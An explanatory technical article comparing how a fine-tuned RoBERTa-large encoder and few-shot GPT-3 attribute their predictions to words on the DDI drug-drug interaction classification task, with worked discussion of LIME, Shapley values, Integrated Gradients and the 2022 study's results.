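# Do fine-tuned encoders and few-shot GPT-3 rely on the same signals? Comparing their feature attributions on one classification task

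## What was compared, and on what task?

Two language models can give a sentence the same label while relying on different words. Accuracy can't show whether this happened, since it depends only on the labels. Researchers try to find out with feature attribution, which scores each word of the input by how much it contributed to a model's output. They can then compare the two models' scores.

In *Thinking about GPT-3 In-Context Learning for Biomedical IE?*, Jiménez Gutiérrez, McNeal and colleagues (2022) compared the scores that feature attribution gives each word for two models, RoBERTa-large and GPT-3. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a fairly small network, on labelled examples of the task. They left the weights of GPT-3, a far larger network, unchanged and put solved examples in its input instead. Both models had to classify what a sentence from the medical literature states about two drugs.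 Their word scores matched closely on some sentences but differed on others, where the correct answer was that the sentence states no interaction.

GPT-3 dates from 2020 and later models have superseded it, so findings about it may not apply to current systems. But practitioners still have to choose between training a small model and prompting a large one.

### Drug interactions as a labelling task

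Relation extraction means finding which relations a text states between the entities it names. Researchers usually treat it as classification. *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data* (Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines the task as choosing which relation $r$ from a fixed set $R$ holds between two entities $e_1$ and $e_2$ in a sentence $s$, or answering that none does. To cover a whole sentence, one classifies each pair of entities separately.

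Here the entities are drugs. *SemEval-2013 Task 9* (Segura-Bedmar, Martínez and Herrero-Zazo, 2013) defines a drug-drug interaction (DDI) as a change in the effects of one drug caused by the presence of another. Such interactions can be dangerous, and reports of them are scattered across journals, so researchers want to find them automatically. The 2022 comparison used the dataset from *The DDI corpus* (Herrero-Zazo, Segura-Bedmar and colleagues, 2013), which contains 792 texts from DrugBank, a drug database, and 233 abstracts from MedLine, a database of medical research. Pharmacists marked 5,028 interactions in these texts and sorted them into four types.

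| Label | What the sentence gives | Number in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | What happens when the drugs are combined, including a change in a drug's action | 2,069 |
| Mechanism | How one drug alters the absorption, distribution, metabolism or elimination of another | 1,625 |
| Advice | A recommendation about using the drugs together | 1,050 |
| Int | That an interaction exists, with no further detail | 284 |

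The fifth label, the none class, is for pairs of drugs with no interaction stated in the sentence. It is by far the most common label. The version of the dataset that Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues used has 33,508 pairs, and if about 5,000 of them interact, roughly 85 percent belong to the none class.

Most of what follows uses one sentence from the corpus, which *Multichannel Convolutional Neural Network for Biological Relation Extraction* gives as an example of the mechanism label: "Grepafloxacin, like other quinolones, may inhibit the metabolism of caffeine and theobromine." Grepafloxacin is an antibiotic in the quinolone class, and theobromine is a relative of caffeine found in cocoa. The four names make six pairs. On a plain reading, four pairs get the label mechanism, because grepafloxacin and the quinolones each inhibit the metabolism of caffeine and of theobromine. The other two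 get none, because the sentence states no interaction between grepafloxacin and the quinolones, or between caffeine and theobromine.

Experts disagree about some of the labels. Herrero-Zazo and colleagues had two pharmacists annotate part of the corpus independently and measured their agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa for interactions was 0.84 on the DrugBank texts and 0.62 on the MedLine abstracts, but it was only 0.42 for the mechanism label in DrugBank, partly because the annotators found some mechanisms hard to tell from effects. So when two models disagree about whether to label an interaction as mechanism or effect, they may be disagreeing where the experts did. The dataset is still in use, and is one of the two benchmarks for *RexDrug* (2026), a system for extracting drug combinations.

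### The fine-tuned encoder

An encoder is a network that turns a text into vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). RoBERTa follows the design of *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which puts a special classification token in front of the text and passes the whole sequence through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector with information from all the other tokens, to its left and right, so the classification token's vector at the top layer can carry information from anywhere in the text.

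Call that vector $C$, a list of $H$ numbers. An output layer, which is a matrix $W$ with one row for each label, turns it into probabilities:

$$p(\text{label} \mid \text{sentence}) = \mathrm{softmax}(CW^\top)$$

The product gives one number per label, and the softmax rescales these numbers to be positive and sum to 1. In the larger BERT model $H$ is 1,024, so for five labels $W$ has 5,120 entries. Only $W$ is trained from scratch. The rest of the network is first pretrained on unlabelled text. Pretraining selects 15 percent of the tokens, replaces most of them with a mask token, and adjusts the weights until the network predicts the originals well from the context on both sides. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of the task and changes every weight in the network, including $W$.

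In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) changed BERT's training more than the model itself. They trained for longer, used over 160 gigabytes of English text instead of 16, and dropped a second pretraining objective, which was to predict whether two passages belong together. Encoders of this kind are still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast classifiers, describes the same arrangement of classification token and output layer, but notes that a single vector discards information held in other tokens and lower layers.

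Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on sets of 100 labelled examples, split evenly across the five labels. They replaced the two drug names with placeholder tokens to show the model which pair to judge. For grepafloxacin and caffeine, the encoder's input reads "[first placeholder], like other quinolones, may inhibit the metabolism of [second placeholder] and theobromine."

### GPT-3 with a few examples

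GPT-3 has no output layer for drug interactions. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained it only to assign a probability to every token that might come next in a text. It works from left to right, so each token's vector draws only on what precedes it.

Few-shot prompting makes a classifier out of this. The user writes a few solved examples, called demonstrations, into the input, adds the unsolved case in the same format, and lets the model continue. No weight changes at any point. Where the answer has to come from a fixed list, Brown and colleagues compare the probabilities that the model gives to the candidate answers and take the highest. If $D$ stands for the demonstrations and $v(y)$ for the word that expresses label $y$, the prediction is

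$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; p\big(v(y) \mid D, s, e_1, e_2\big)$$

For the DDI task, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues put at most five demonstrations in each prompt, choosing them for each test sentence from the same 100 labelled examples used to train the encoder. Each demonstration consists of a sentence, the names of two drugs in it, and the label word. The label words are "advice", "effect", "mechanism", "other" (for the int type) and "none". One of the prompt wordings they tried asks how the two drugs interact according to the sentence and lists those five words as options. GPT-3's answer is the token among them to which it assigns the highest probability.

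Besides the words they might rely on, the two classifiers differ in size, pretraining, use of labelled examples and input. RoBERTa-large has about 354 million parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion, close to 500 times as many. RoBERTa learned to fill gaps using context on both sides, while GPT-3 learned to continue text. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, with 60 percent of the training mix coming from a filtered crawl of the web and the rest from other web pages, books and Wikipedia. Training on the labelled examples changed RoBERTa's weights, whereas GPT-3 was given its examples in the prompt and its weights stayed the same. GPT-3's prompt also contains the names "grepafloxacin" and "caffeine", so anything its pretraining text included about those substances can influence the answer. RoBERTa's input has placeholders instead of the two names, so it has to classify from the remaining words.

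### Scores, cues and structure

In an example with invented numbers, both models give the label mechanism a probability of 0.9 for the pair grepafloxacin and caffeine. If deleting "inhibit" and rerunning one model lowers its probability to 0.3, "inhibit" gets a score of 0.6. If deleting "other" leaves the probability at 0.9, "other" gets zero. Scoring each word in turn gives a feature attribution for that model on that sentence. This is the simplest of several methods. For the second model, the probability might fall only a little when "inhibit" is deleted and a lot when "metabolism" is deleted. The two models would then agree on the label but differ in the words that support it.

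"Inhibit" and "metabolism" are surface cues for the mechanism label. A surface cue is a word or short string that is associated with a label regardless of its role in the sentence, so a classifier can use it without determining what inhibits what. Phrase-level structure is information carried by how the words combine. "Like other quinolones" marks grepafloxacin as a member of a class, and the "and" near the end joins caffeine and theobromine as two substances whose metabolism is inhibited. These phrases determine the label for the two none pairs, though their words don't mention the absence of an interaction.

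For grepafloxacin and caffeine, cue and structure lead to the same answer, so a high score on "inhibit" would be consistent with a model that uses either. Caffeine and theobromine distinguish the two, because the cues are still there but the correct label is none. A classifier that predicted mechanism whenever a sentence contained "inhibit the metabolism" would be right on four of the six pairs.

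### When the cue appears without the relation

The corpus has many such traps. Herrero-Zazo and colleagues illustrate the int label with a sentence reporting that the interaction of omeprazole and ketoconazole "has been established". *Drug-Drug Interaction Extraction via Recurrent Hybrid Convolutional Neural Networks* includes a none-class example in which the interactions between Uroxatral and other alpha-blockers "have not been determined". Both sentences mention an interaction, so a model that relies on that word will misclassify the second. Memorising the drugs would not help either, because another sentence in the corpus advises against combining Uroxatral with other alpha-blockers and is labelled advice.

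Rosenman and colleagues measured how often fine-tuned encoders make this kind of mistake outside medicine, using models trained on TACRED, a large general relation dataset. Given a sentence in which Ed was born in 1561, the son of John, a model that only checks for a birth, a person and a year will also assign 1561 to John as his birth year. The researchers collected 3,000 real sentences with several candidate pairs each and scored the models separately on pairs where the relation holds and pairs where it does not. An encoder called SpanBERT was right on 89.7 percent of the first group and 42.5 percent of the second. This comparison is somewhat unfair to SpanBERT, because the researchers had used its own suspicious predictions to find the sentences. RoBERTa, which was not used in the selection, still dropped from 82.9 to 65.3 percent.

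Rosenman and colleagues trace the weakness to the training data. TACRED's annotators labelled only 17.2 percent of the pairs whose types fit some relation, and they seldom labelled two pairs in one sentence, so checking which pair the wording was about would have done little to improve a model's predictions in training. When Rosenman and colleagues added half of their hard examples to the training set and tested on the other half, RoBERTa's accuracy on pairs without the relation rose from 68.0 to 82.6 percent. The DDI training data covers such cases better, because every pair of drugs in a sentence has a label and cases like caffeine and theobromine are included. However, 100 examples spread evenly over five labels include only about 20 none pairs.

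Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues concluded from their attributions that GPT-3 was more prone to surface signals than the fine-tuned model. The evidence above might suggest the opposite, and Brown and colleagues expected something similar in 2020. They listed the potential to exploit spurious features of the training data among the drawbacks of fine-tuning, and a smaller risk of learning too narrow a distribution among the advantages of few-shot prompting.

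Later studies do show prompted models inventing relations on the same dataset. In *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model assigns an interaction to a pair that has none. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, the rate on DDI was 83.8 percent with instructions alone and 55.6 percent with a fuller prompt that included examples. A prompting method built on text-davinci-003, a later member of the GPT-3 family, had a rate of 47.8 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the Qwen model's rate only to 52.5 percent, so fine-tuned models do not always invent fewer relations than prompted ones. Yang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to superficial lexical patterns, such as phrases that often occur together. That is plausible, but a model could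 wrongly link caffeine to theobromine for other reasons, and an error count does not show which words influenced it.

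## How are attributions computed when the model can only be queried?

RoBERTa's weights are public, but OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights and offered the model only through an API, which takes in a text and returns a continuation with token probabilities. A method that scores words for both models can therefore use only the input text and the output that the API returns.

### Gradients need the weights

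Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, its embedding. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one of those numbers changes slightly. With access to the weights, software can compute the gradient for every number in the input in one backward pass through the network, so gradient methods need little compute.

Plain gradients can miss words that matter. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though changing $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A classifier that is nearly certain of its label can be in a similarly flat region.

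Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$. The score of input number $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. For text, the baseline can be an embedding of all zeros, and summing the scores across a token's embedding dimensions gives one score per token. Approximating the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient calls.

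An API user can't make those calls. They can't adjust the embeddings by hand either, because the API accepts only text, and text can't express a tiny change to the embedding of "inhibit". The obstacle is lack of access to the model's weights. Users who have the weights can run Integrated Gradients on generative models with the software library described in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023).

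If we used Integrated Gradients on RoBERTa and another method on GPT-3, a difference in scores might come from the methods. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, a baseline of zeros and the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values, another widely used method, split it equally, and neither answer is wrong. A fair comparison therefore needs one method that works on both models, which means removing words and observing how the output changes. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues chose such a method, LIME, because it would make GPT-3's scores directly comparable with RoBERTa's.

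### Which output do the scores explain?

Removal methods explain a single number: the encoder's probability for one label, or GPT-3's probability for the matching label word, such as "mechanism".

The encoder's five label probabilities always sum to 1, but GPT-3 spreads its probability over a whole vocabulary, so the five label words may get only part of it. Suppose "mechanism" has a probability of 0.45 and the other four label words share 0.05. If removing a word halves all five probabilities, "mechanism" falls to 0.225 and the removed word gets a score of 0.225, even though "mechanism" is as likely relative to the other labels as before. Dividing each label word's probability by the total for all five corrects this. The share of "mechanism" is then 0.9 both before and after the removal, and the score is zero.

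Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues found that a given set of demonstrations biased GPT-3 towards certain labels whatever the test sentence was. To calibrate the model, they replaced the sentence and the drug names with "N/A", then rescaled the outputs so that all labels came out equal on that empty prompt. This can change which label is chosen. If the empty prompt gives "mechanism" 0.4 and "none" 0.1, and a real sentence gives them 0.5 and 0.2, dividing each by its empty-prompt value yields 1.25 for "mechanism" and 2 for "none". Attributions computed from the raw probabilities could therefore explain a label that the calibrated model would not choose. The paper's account of its LIME runs does not specify whether they used raw or calibrated outputs.

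Attributions also depend on whether they explain the label's probability or its logarithm. Miglani and colleagues use the logarithm, which lets them score a label of several tokens by adding the log probabilities of each token. On the log scale, a fall from 0.9 to 0.3 is the same size as a fall from 0.03 to 0.01, since both divide the probability by three, but on the plain probability scale the first is thirty times as large. Neither scale is uniquely correct, but the comparison must use the same one for both models.

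### Removing one word at a time

Let $N$ be the set of words that may be removed, $d$ their number, and $f(S)$ the output when only the words in $S$ remain, with the rest of the input unchanged. The leave-one-out score of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = f(N) - f(N \setminus \{i\})$$

This takes one query for the intact text and one for each word tested. The grepafloxacin sentence has twelve words. If the two drug names in question stay in place, ten words remain to be tested, which takes eleven queries.

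Leave-one-out scores can miss important words when those words are redundant. Suppose that either "inhibit" or "metabolism" alone keeps the probability of the mechanism label at 0.9, and that it falls to 0.3 only when both are removed. Removing either word by itself leaves the probability unchanged, so both get a score of zero, even though the prediction depends on them. Detecting this dependence requires removing words together.

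### LIME: fitting a line to many damaged texts

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which removes random sets of words and fits a simple model to the results. In one example, a classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity was right on 94 percent of unseen posts, but LIME traced a prediction to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

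Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out the standard procedure for text. LIME draws a number $s$ between 1 and $d$ at random, removes $s$ randomly chosen words, and queries the model with what is left. It repeats this $n$ times, by default 5,000. It records each damaged text $k$ as a row of ones and zeros, with $z_{k,i} = 1$ if word $i$ is still there, and gives the text a weight that depends on how much is missing:

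$$\pi_k = \exp\left(-\frac{\big(1 - \sqrt{1 - s_k/d}\,\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth $\nu$ controls how fast the weight falls and is 0.25 by default. With ten removable words, a text that has lost one word gets a weight of 0.98, a text that has lost five gets 0.50, and a text that has lost nine gets 0.02. LIME then looks for the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi_k\Big(f(z_k) - \beta_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{d}\beta_i z_{k,i}\Big)^2 + \lambda \lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

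The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the score of word $i$. The last term is a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. Its default strength is $\lambda = 1$, which Mardaoui and Garreau treat as negligible because 5,000 texts far outnumber the few dozen words of a typical document.

LIME mostly gives the right answer where that answer is known. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that for a linear model its scores are close to the model's coefficients multiplied by the input values, and that for simple decision trees the decisive words get large scores. But they found no principled way to choose the bandwidth $\nu$, which can affect the scores a lot. In one of their experiments, the word "came" had a negative score with $\nu$ near 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. Scores can also vary because LIME samples at random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this, whereas *When Explanations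 Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes its instability across repeated runs as documented, and its speed as one reason people still use it.

The time needed to compute attributions depends on the model. Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds for 5,000 queries to a random forest on a laptop, but about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an image network. With GPT-3, each of the 5,000 queries would be a paid call that included both the demonstrations and the test sentence.

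### Shapley values: averaging over all orders

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Applied to text, one starts with every removable word missing, puts the words back one by one in some order, and credits each word with the change in output when it returns. A word's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Grouping the orders by which words are already present gives

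$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

In the example with two redundant words, whichever word is restored first raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.9, so it gets a credit of 0.6 and the other gets 0. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so "inhibit" and "metabolism" both have a Shapley value of 0.3. The values sum to 0.6, the difference between the intact text and the text without either word.

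The exact computation needs a query for every subset of words, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra word, from 1,024 for ten removable words to more than a billion for thirty. The usual alternative is to sample random orders and average over them, which takes about $d$ queries per order and gives the correct value on average.

Kernel SHAP is another shortcut. Lundberg and Lee showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if one replaces its weights with particular ones, and that this needs fewer queries than sampling orders for similar accuracy. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the weight for a text with $|z|$ of its $d$ words left as

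$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

For a ten-word input, Kernel SHAP gives a combined weight of 1 to the ten texts that lack one word, and the same to the ten texts with only one word left. The texts with five words left have a combined weight of 0.36. Kernel SHAP therefore weights nearly empty texts as heavily as nearly complete ones, while LIME gives nearly empty texts almost no weight. This difference alone can make the two methods produce different attributions for the same model.

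| Method | What the user needs | Queries, 10 words | Queries, 30 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Weights | 20 to 300 gradient calls | 20 to 300 gradient calls |
| Leave-one-out | Output probability | 11 | 31 |
| LIME, default | Output probability | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Shapley values, exact | Output probability | 1,024 | 1,073,741,824 |
| Shapley values, 100 sampled orders | Output probability | about 1,000 | about 3,000 |

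LIME's default of 5,000 samples is wasteful for a ten-word input, because there are only about a thousand possible texts to draw from and many must be repeated. For longer sentences, computing exact Shapley values is infeasible.

### What goes in the gap?

All of these formulas require removing a word, which can be done in more than one way. Deleting "inhibit" gives "may the metabolism of caffeine", and every later word moves up one place. Replacing it with a mask token or a filler word keeps the positions but adds something that was not in the sentence. Versions of LIME also differ in how they remove words. Mardaoui and Garreau describe deletion, while *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) analyses a version that replaces each removed word with an unknown-word token.

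The main objection to all removal operators is that they produce texts unlike anything in the training data, so the output may drop because the text is strange rather than because the missing word mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem in 2017 and reported that they could think of no empirical test that distinguished between the damaged input, a badly behaved model and a bad attribution method as the cause. The problem gets worse as more words are removed. Leave-one-out removes one word, but LIME removes about half the words on average, and Shapley values use texts with almost no words left.

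Comparing RoBERTa with GPT-3 is also difficult because the same gap may differ more from one model's training data than from the other's. RoBERTa was pretrained to fill in masked tokens, but GPT-3 has no mask token, so Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues put the word BLANK in its gaps. They saw no large difference in the scores when they tried other fillers. This is some evidence that the choice of filler matters little, but every filler still leaves a gap.

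Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid unnatural texts. Miglani and colleagues recommend replacing a word with a plausible alternative. In a prompt about a man who lives in Palm Coast, Florida, they would swap the city for Seattle and the state for Washington, and treat city and state as a single unit if the two go together. The score then depends on which alternative is chosen. Replacing "inhibit" with "resemble" would make the mechanism label wrong, but replacing it with "increase" would leave a sentence about altered metabolism, for which the label is still right. A low score after replacing it with "increase" would therefore not show that the model ignores the verb.

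A language model can also write the replacements. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) describes a method called ReAGent that uses RoBERTa for this but requires extra computation. That would be awkward here, because RoBERTa is one of the two models being compared and would be writing the test texts for both.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a replacement at all. They average over every token $t$ in the vocabulary, weighted by how likely the model considers $t$ in that position given the rest of the prompt. For a prompt $p$ and a response $r$, the score of the token at position $i$ is

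$$A_i = \log \frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\sum_{t} \Pr(r \mid p_{i \to t})\,\Pr(t \mid p_{-i})}$$

where $p_{i \to t}$ is the prompt with $t$ in position $i$ and $p_{-i}$ is the prompt with that position left open. This is elegant, and it answers a slightly different question. If the context makes a word easy to guess, the average hardly differs from the original and the score is small. Suppose that after "may" and before "the metabolism of" the model gives 80 percent of the probability to "inhibit" and verbs like it, for which the mechanism label has a probability of 0.9, and 20 percent to words for which it has 0.3. The average is 0.78 and the score is $\log(0.9/0.78)$, about 0.14. With a gap that lowered the probability to 0.3, the same logarithm would be 1.10. The model may depend heavily on the verb in both cases.

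Huang and Chan examine soft removal, a way to check attributions after they are computed. It randomly sets word embeddings to zero, and words with higher scores are more likely to be kept. If the scores are good, the remaining words should preserve the model's output. But a method that gives every word a high score keeps more words, so it does better on this test however well it ranks them. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. Soft removal still requires access to the embeddings, so it can't be used on GPT-3, and an all-zero embedding is hardly a natural input either.

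None of these remedies seems likely to be best in general. Kernel SHAP usually replaces removed features with values from a fixed reference, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that it then assumes features are independent, which words in a sentence are not. Alternatives that account for the dependence between words give less credit to words that their neighbours imply, which may or may not be what one wants.

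### When the API returns only text

LIME, leave-one-out scores and Shapley values don't require access to the model's weights, but the versions described so far need a probability for each query. The 2022 comparison got these probabilities from the GPT-3 API, but other closed models may not provide them. In May 2026, Shilpika and colleagues wrote that token probabilities are easy to obtain when the model runs locally, and explicitly excluded chatbots and vendors' APIs from that statement. Their method is therefore unsuitable for a closed model that doesn't return probabilities.

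A user who sees only the model's answers can estimate the probability of an answer by asking the same question many times and counting. If 90 of 100 answers are "mechanism", its probability is about 0.9, provided that the API samples answers at random. With 100 answers to each version of the text, a user can't reliably distinguish a probability of 0.9 from one of 0.85, because the standard error of the difference is about 0.047, almost as large as the difference itself. With 1,000 answers to each version, the standard error falls to 0.015. For a sentence with ten removable words, leave-one-out scores of that precision would take 11,000 queries.

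Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, built a tool for models that can only be queried, and it also works when the answers are free text. It replaces a token with one of its nearest neighbours, meaning tokens with similar embeddings, and collects a set of answers to each of the original and altered prompts. It then measures how similar the answers are in meaning, within the original set and between the two sets. If the answers differ more between the sets than within the original one, the token has an effect, and a statistical test estimates whether chance could explain the difference. The tool takes its embeddings from a separate source, so it needs only the model's answers. With five neighbours per word and 20 answers per altered prompt, ten words would take 1,000 queries, plus those for the original prompt.

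Replacing words with near neighbours also keeps the altered prompts fairly natural, but it tests something narrower than removing them does. In the drug task, if swapping "inhibit" for a near-synonym makes no difference, the model may be ignoring the verb, or it may be correctly treating both verbs as signs of the same relation, so the result doesn't show whether the model relies on the verb.

### The three-token window

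Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues had access to probabilities but a limited budget, so they modified LIME. They moved a three-token window along the sentence and removed the tokens inside it, instead of removing random sets of words. This reduced the number of queries and let them see the effect of removing short phrases. They never removed the two drugs in question or GPT-3's demonstrations. They then divided each example's scores by the largest one to make the effects easier to see.

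The window has a cost that a small example makes clear. Take a sentence of seven words in which only the fourth matters: removing it lowers the probability by 0.6, and removing any other word has no effect. If the window moves one word at a time and always covers three words, it has five positions. Write $w_i$ for the score of word $i$, and require the scores in each window to add up to the drop that the window causes:

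$$
\begin{aligned}
w_1 + w_2 + w_3 &= 0\\
w_2 + w_3 + w_4 &= 0.6\\
w_3 + w_4 + w_5 &= 0.6\\
w_4 + w_5 + w_6 &= 0.6\\
w_5 + w_6 + w_7 &= 0
\end{aligned}
$$

The five equations have seven unknowns, so they have infinitely many solutions, including the true scores. Another solution is $(-0.6,\ 0.6,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.6,\ 0,\ -0.6)$, which fits every window perfectly but gives a score of zero to the only word that matters.

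LIME's penalty breaks the tie by favouring small coefficients. When the penalty is very weak, it selects the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients: 0.45 for the fourth word, 0.075 for each of the second, third, fifth and sixth, and −0.15 for each of the two end words. LIME's weights do not break the tie, because they depend only on how many words are missing, and every full window removes three.

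The default penalty of 1 has a noticeable effect here because there are only five texts. The table shows this effect when the drops are fitted directly with equal weights, along with two other ways of placing the windows.

| Design | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 | Word 6 | Word 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full windows, very weak penalty | −0.15 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.075 | −0.15 |
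| Full windows, penalty of 1 | −0.08 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.05 | −0.08 |
| Shorter windows added at both ends, very weak penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Windows that do not overlap, very weak penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Adding windows that cover only the first word, the first two, the last two and the last solves the problem completely but requires four more queries. Windows that do not overlap make it worse, because they can't separate the effect of the fourth word from that of the fifth and sixth. The paper does not give the stride (how far the window moves each time), the treatment of the ends or the penalty, so one can't tell from it which row is closest to what the researchers computed, though they did publish their code.

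Sentence length also affects the error. With full windows and a very weak penalty, a word in the middle of a thirty-word sentence would score 0.56 instead of 0.6, and no other word would be off by more than 0.04. Many sentences in the corpus are long enough for that error to be minor. The blur from a penalty of 1 does not shrink in the same way, and the word would still score only about 0.32 and its immediate neighbours about 0.11. These figures assume that the effects of separate words add up, and interactions between words would distort the scores further.

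Dividing by the largest score then magnifies any error. In the seven-word example with a very weak penalty, the fourth word becomes 1 and the end words, which have no effect, become −0.33. The division also hides the size of the effect, so a sentence whose most important word shifts the probability by 0.02 looks as strong as one where the shift is 0.6.

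## What did the RoBERTa and GPT-3 comparison find, and could its set-up explain the result?

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues published their comparison in December 2022 in the proceedings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They mainly compared accuracy, to find out whether biomedical researchers with few labelled examples should fine-tune a small model or prompt GPT-3. They used feature attribution only afterwards, to explain why GPT-3 did so badly on the "none" class.

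### Design

Earlier studies often chose prompts and training settings using a large labelled validation set. Someone with only 100 labelled examples can't do this, so Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues made every choice using only the 100 training examples. They chose the learning rate and similar settings for RoBERTa-large by five-fold cross-validation, training on 80 examples and testing on the other 20 in rotation. For GPT-3, they compared eight versions of the prompt by testing on each example in turn, with demonstrations drawn from the other 99.

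The researchers repeated the procedure with three different training sets. They tested all models on the same sample of at most 1,000 test pairs, with the same mix of labels as the full test set. The GPT-3 model was the original davinci, and the queries for the whole study cost about $1,500.

RoBERTa-large turned each sentence into a vector, and GPT-3 received as demonstrations the training examples whose vectors were closest to the test sentence's. RoBERTa-large was therefore part of the GPT-3 system too.

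### Accuracy on drug interactions

Precision is the share of a model's predicted interactions that are correct. Recall is the share of true interactions that the model finds and assigns to the right type. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. Labeling a none pair as an interaction lowers precision, but correctly labeling it as none adds nothing to these scores.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
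| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 25.5 | 77.9 | 38.4 |
| PubMedBERT-base, fine-tuned | 19.9 | 79.1 | 31.8 |
| BioBERT-large, fine-tuned | 17.3 | 75.4 | 28.2 |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 9.6 | 48.6 | 16.1 |

PubMedBERT and BioBERT are encoders pretrained on medical articles. The gap between RoBERTa and GPT-3 is much larger than the variation in each model's score across training sets, which had a standard deviation of 2.6 F1 points for RoBERTa and 1.6 for GPT-3.

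Dividing recall by precision gives the number of interactions a model predicts for each real one. The ratio is about 5.1 for GPT-3 and 3.1 for RoBERTa, so both predict far too many. If 15 percent of the test pairs interact, as in the corpus as a whole, GPT-3 labelled more than 70 percent of the "none" pairs as interactions, and RoBERTa more than 35 percent. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors on the training examples. GPT-3 rarely predicted "none", and RoBERTa also made more errors on "none" than on the other labels, though the gap was smaller.

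GPT-3 predicted more interactions than RoBERTa did but found fewer of the real ones. So besides predicting too many interactions, it had trouble telling which pairs interact or in what way.

Enlarging the training set to 200 and then 500 examples improved the fine-tuned encoders but did not help GPT-3 much, so GPT-3 fell further behind on this task. The researchers attribute this partly to the difficulty of retrieving informative "none" examples, because "none" sentences have less distinctive wording than sentences that state an interaction.

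Roy Choudhury and Dey (2024) report almost the same figures in *GPT-3 Powered Information Extraction for Building Robust Knowledge Bases*, but this should not count as an independent replication because they credit the 2022 study for the concept and took their data from the same source. They also print a precision of 99.6 for GPT-3 on drug interactions, which looks like a misprint for 9.6. With a recall of 48.6, a precision of 99.6 would give an F1 of 65, not the 16.1 in their table.

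### The eight sentences

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues show attributions for eight sentences, four with a drug interaction and four without. Both models labelled all four interactions correctly. In one, phenothiazines may antagonise the anorectic (appetite-suppressing) effect of diethylpropion, and both models relied on "anorectic effect". In another, NSAIDs (painkillers) may diminish the blood-pressure-lowering effect of ACE inhibitors. The other two, labelled "advice", are about not taking bromocriptine mesylate with other ergot alkaloids and limiting the dose of vardenafil for patients who also take ritonavir. The researchers describe the two models' scores as agreeing closely on the NSAID sentence and the two advice sentences, and conclude that both models can use surface cues.

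RoBERTa and GPT-3 can easily agree on these four sentences, because two contain "effect", which is also the word GPT-3 has to produce, and the other two contain "recommended", a very clear sign of advice.

On the four none sentences, RoBERTa was right each time and GPT-3 was wrong each time.

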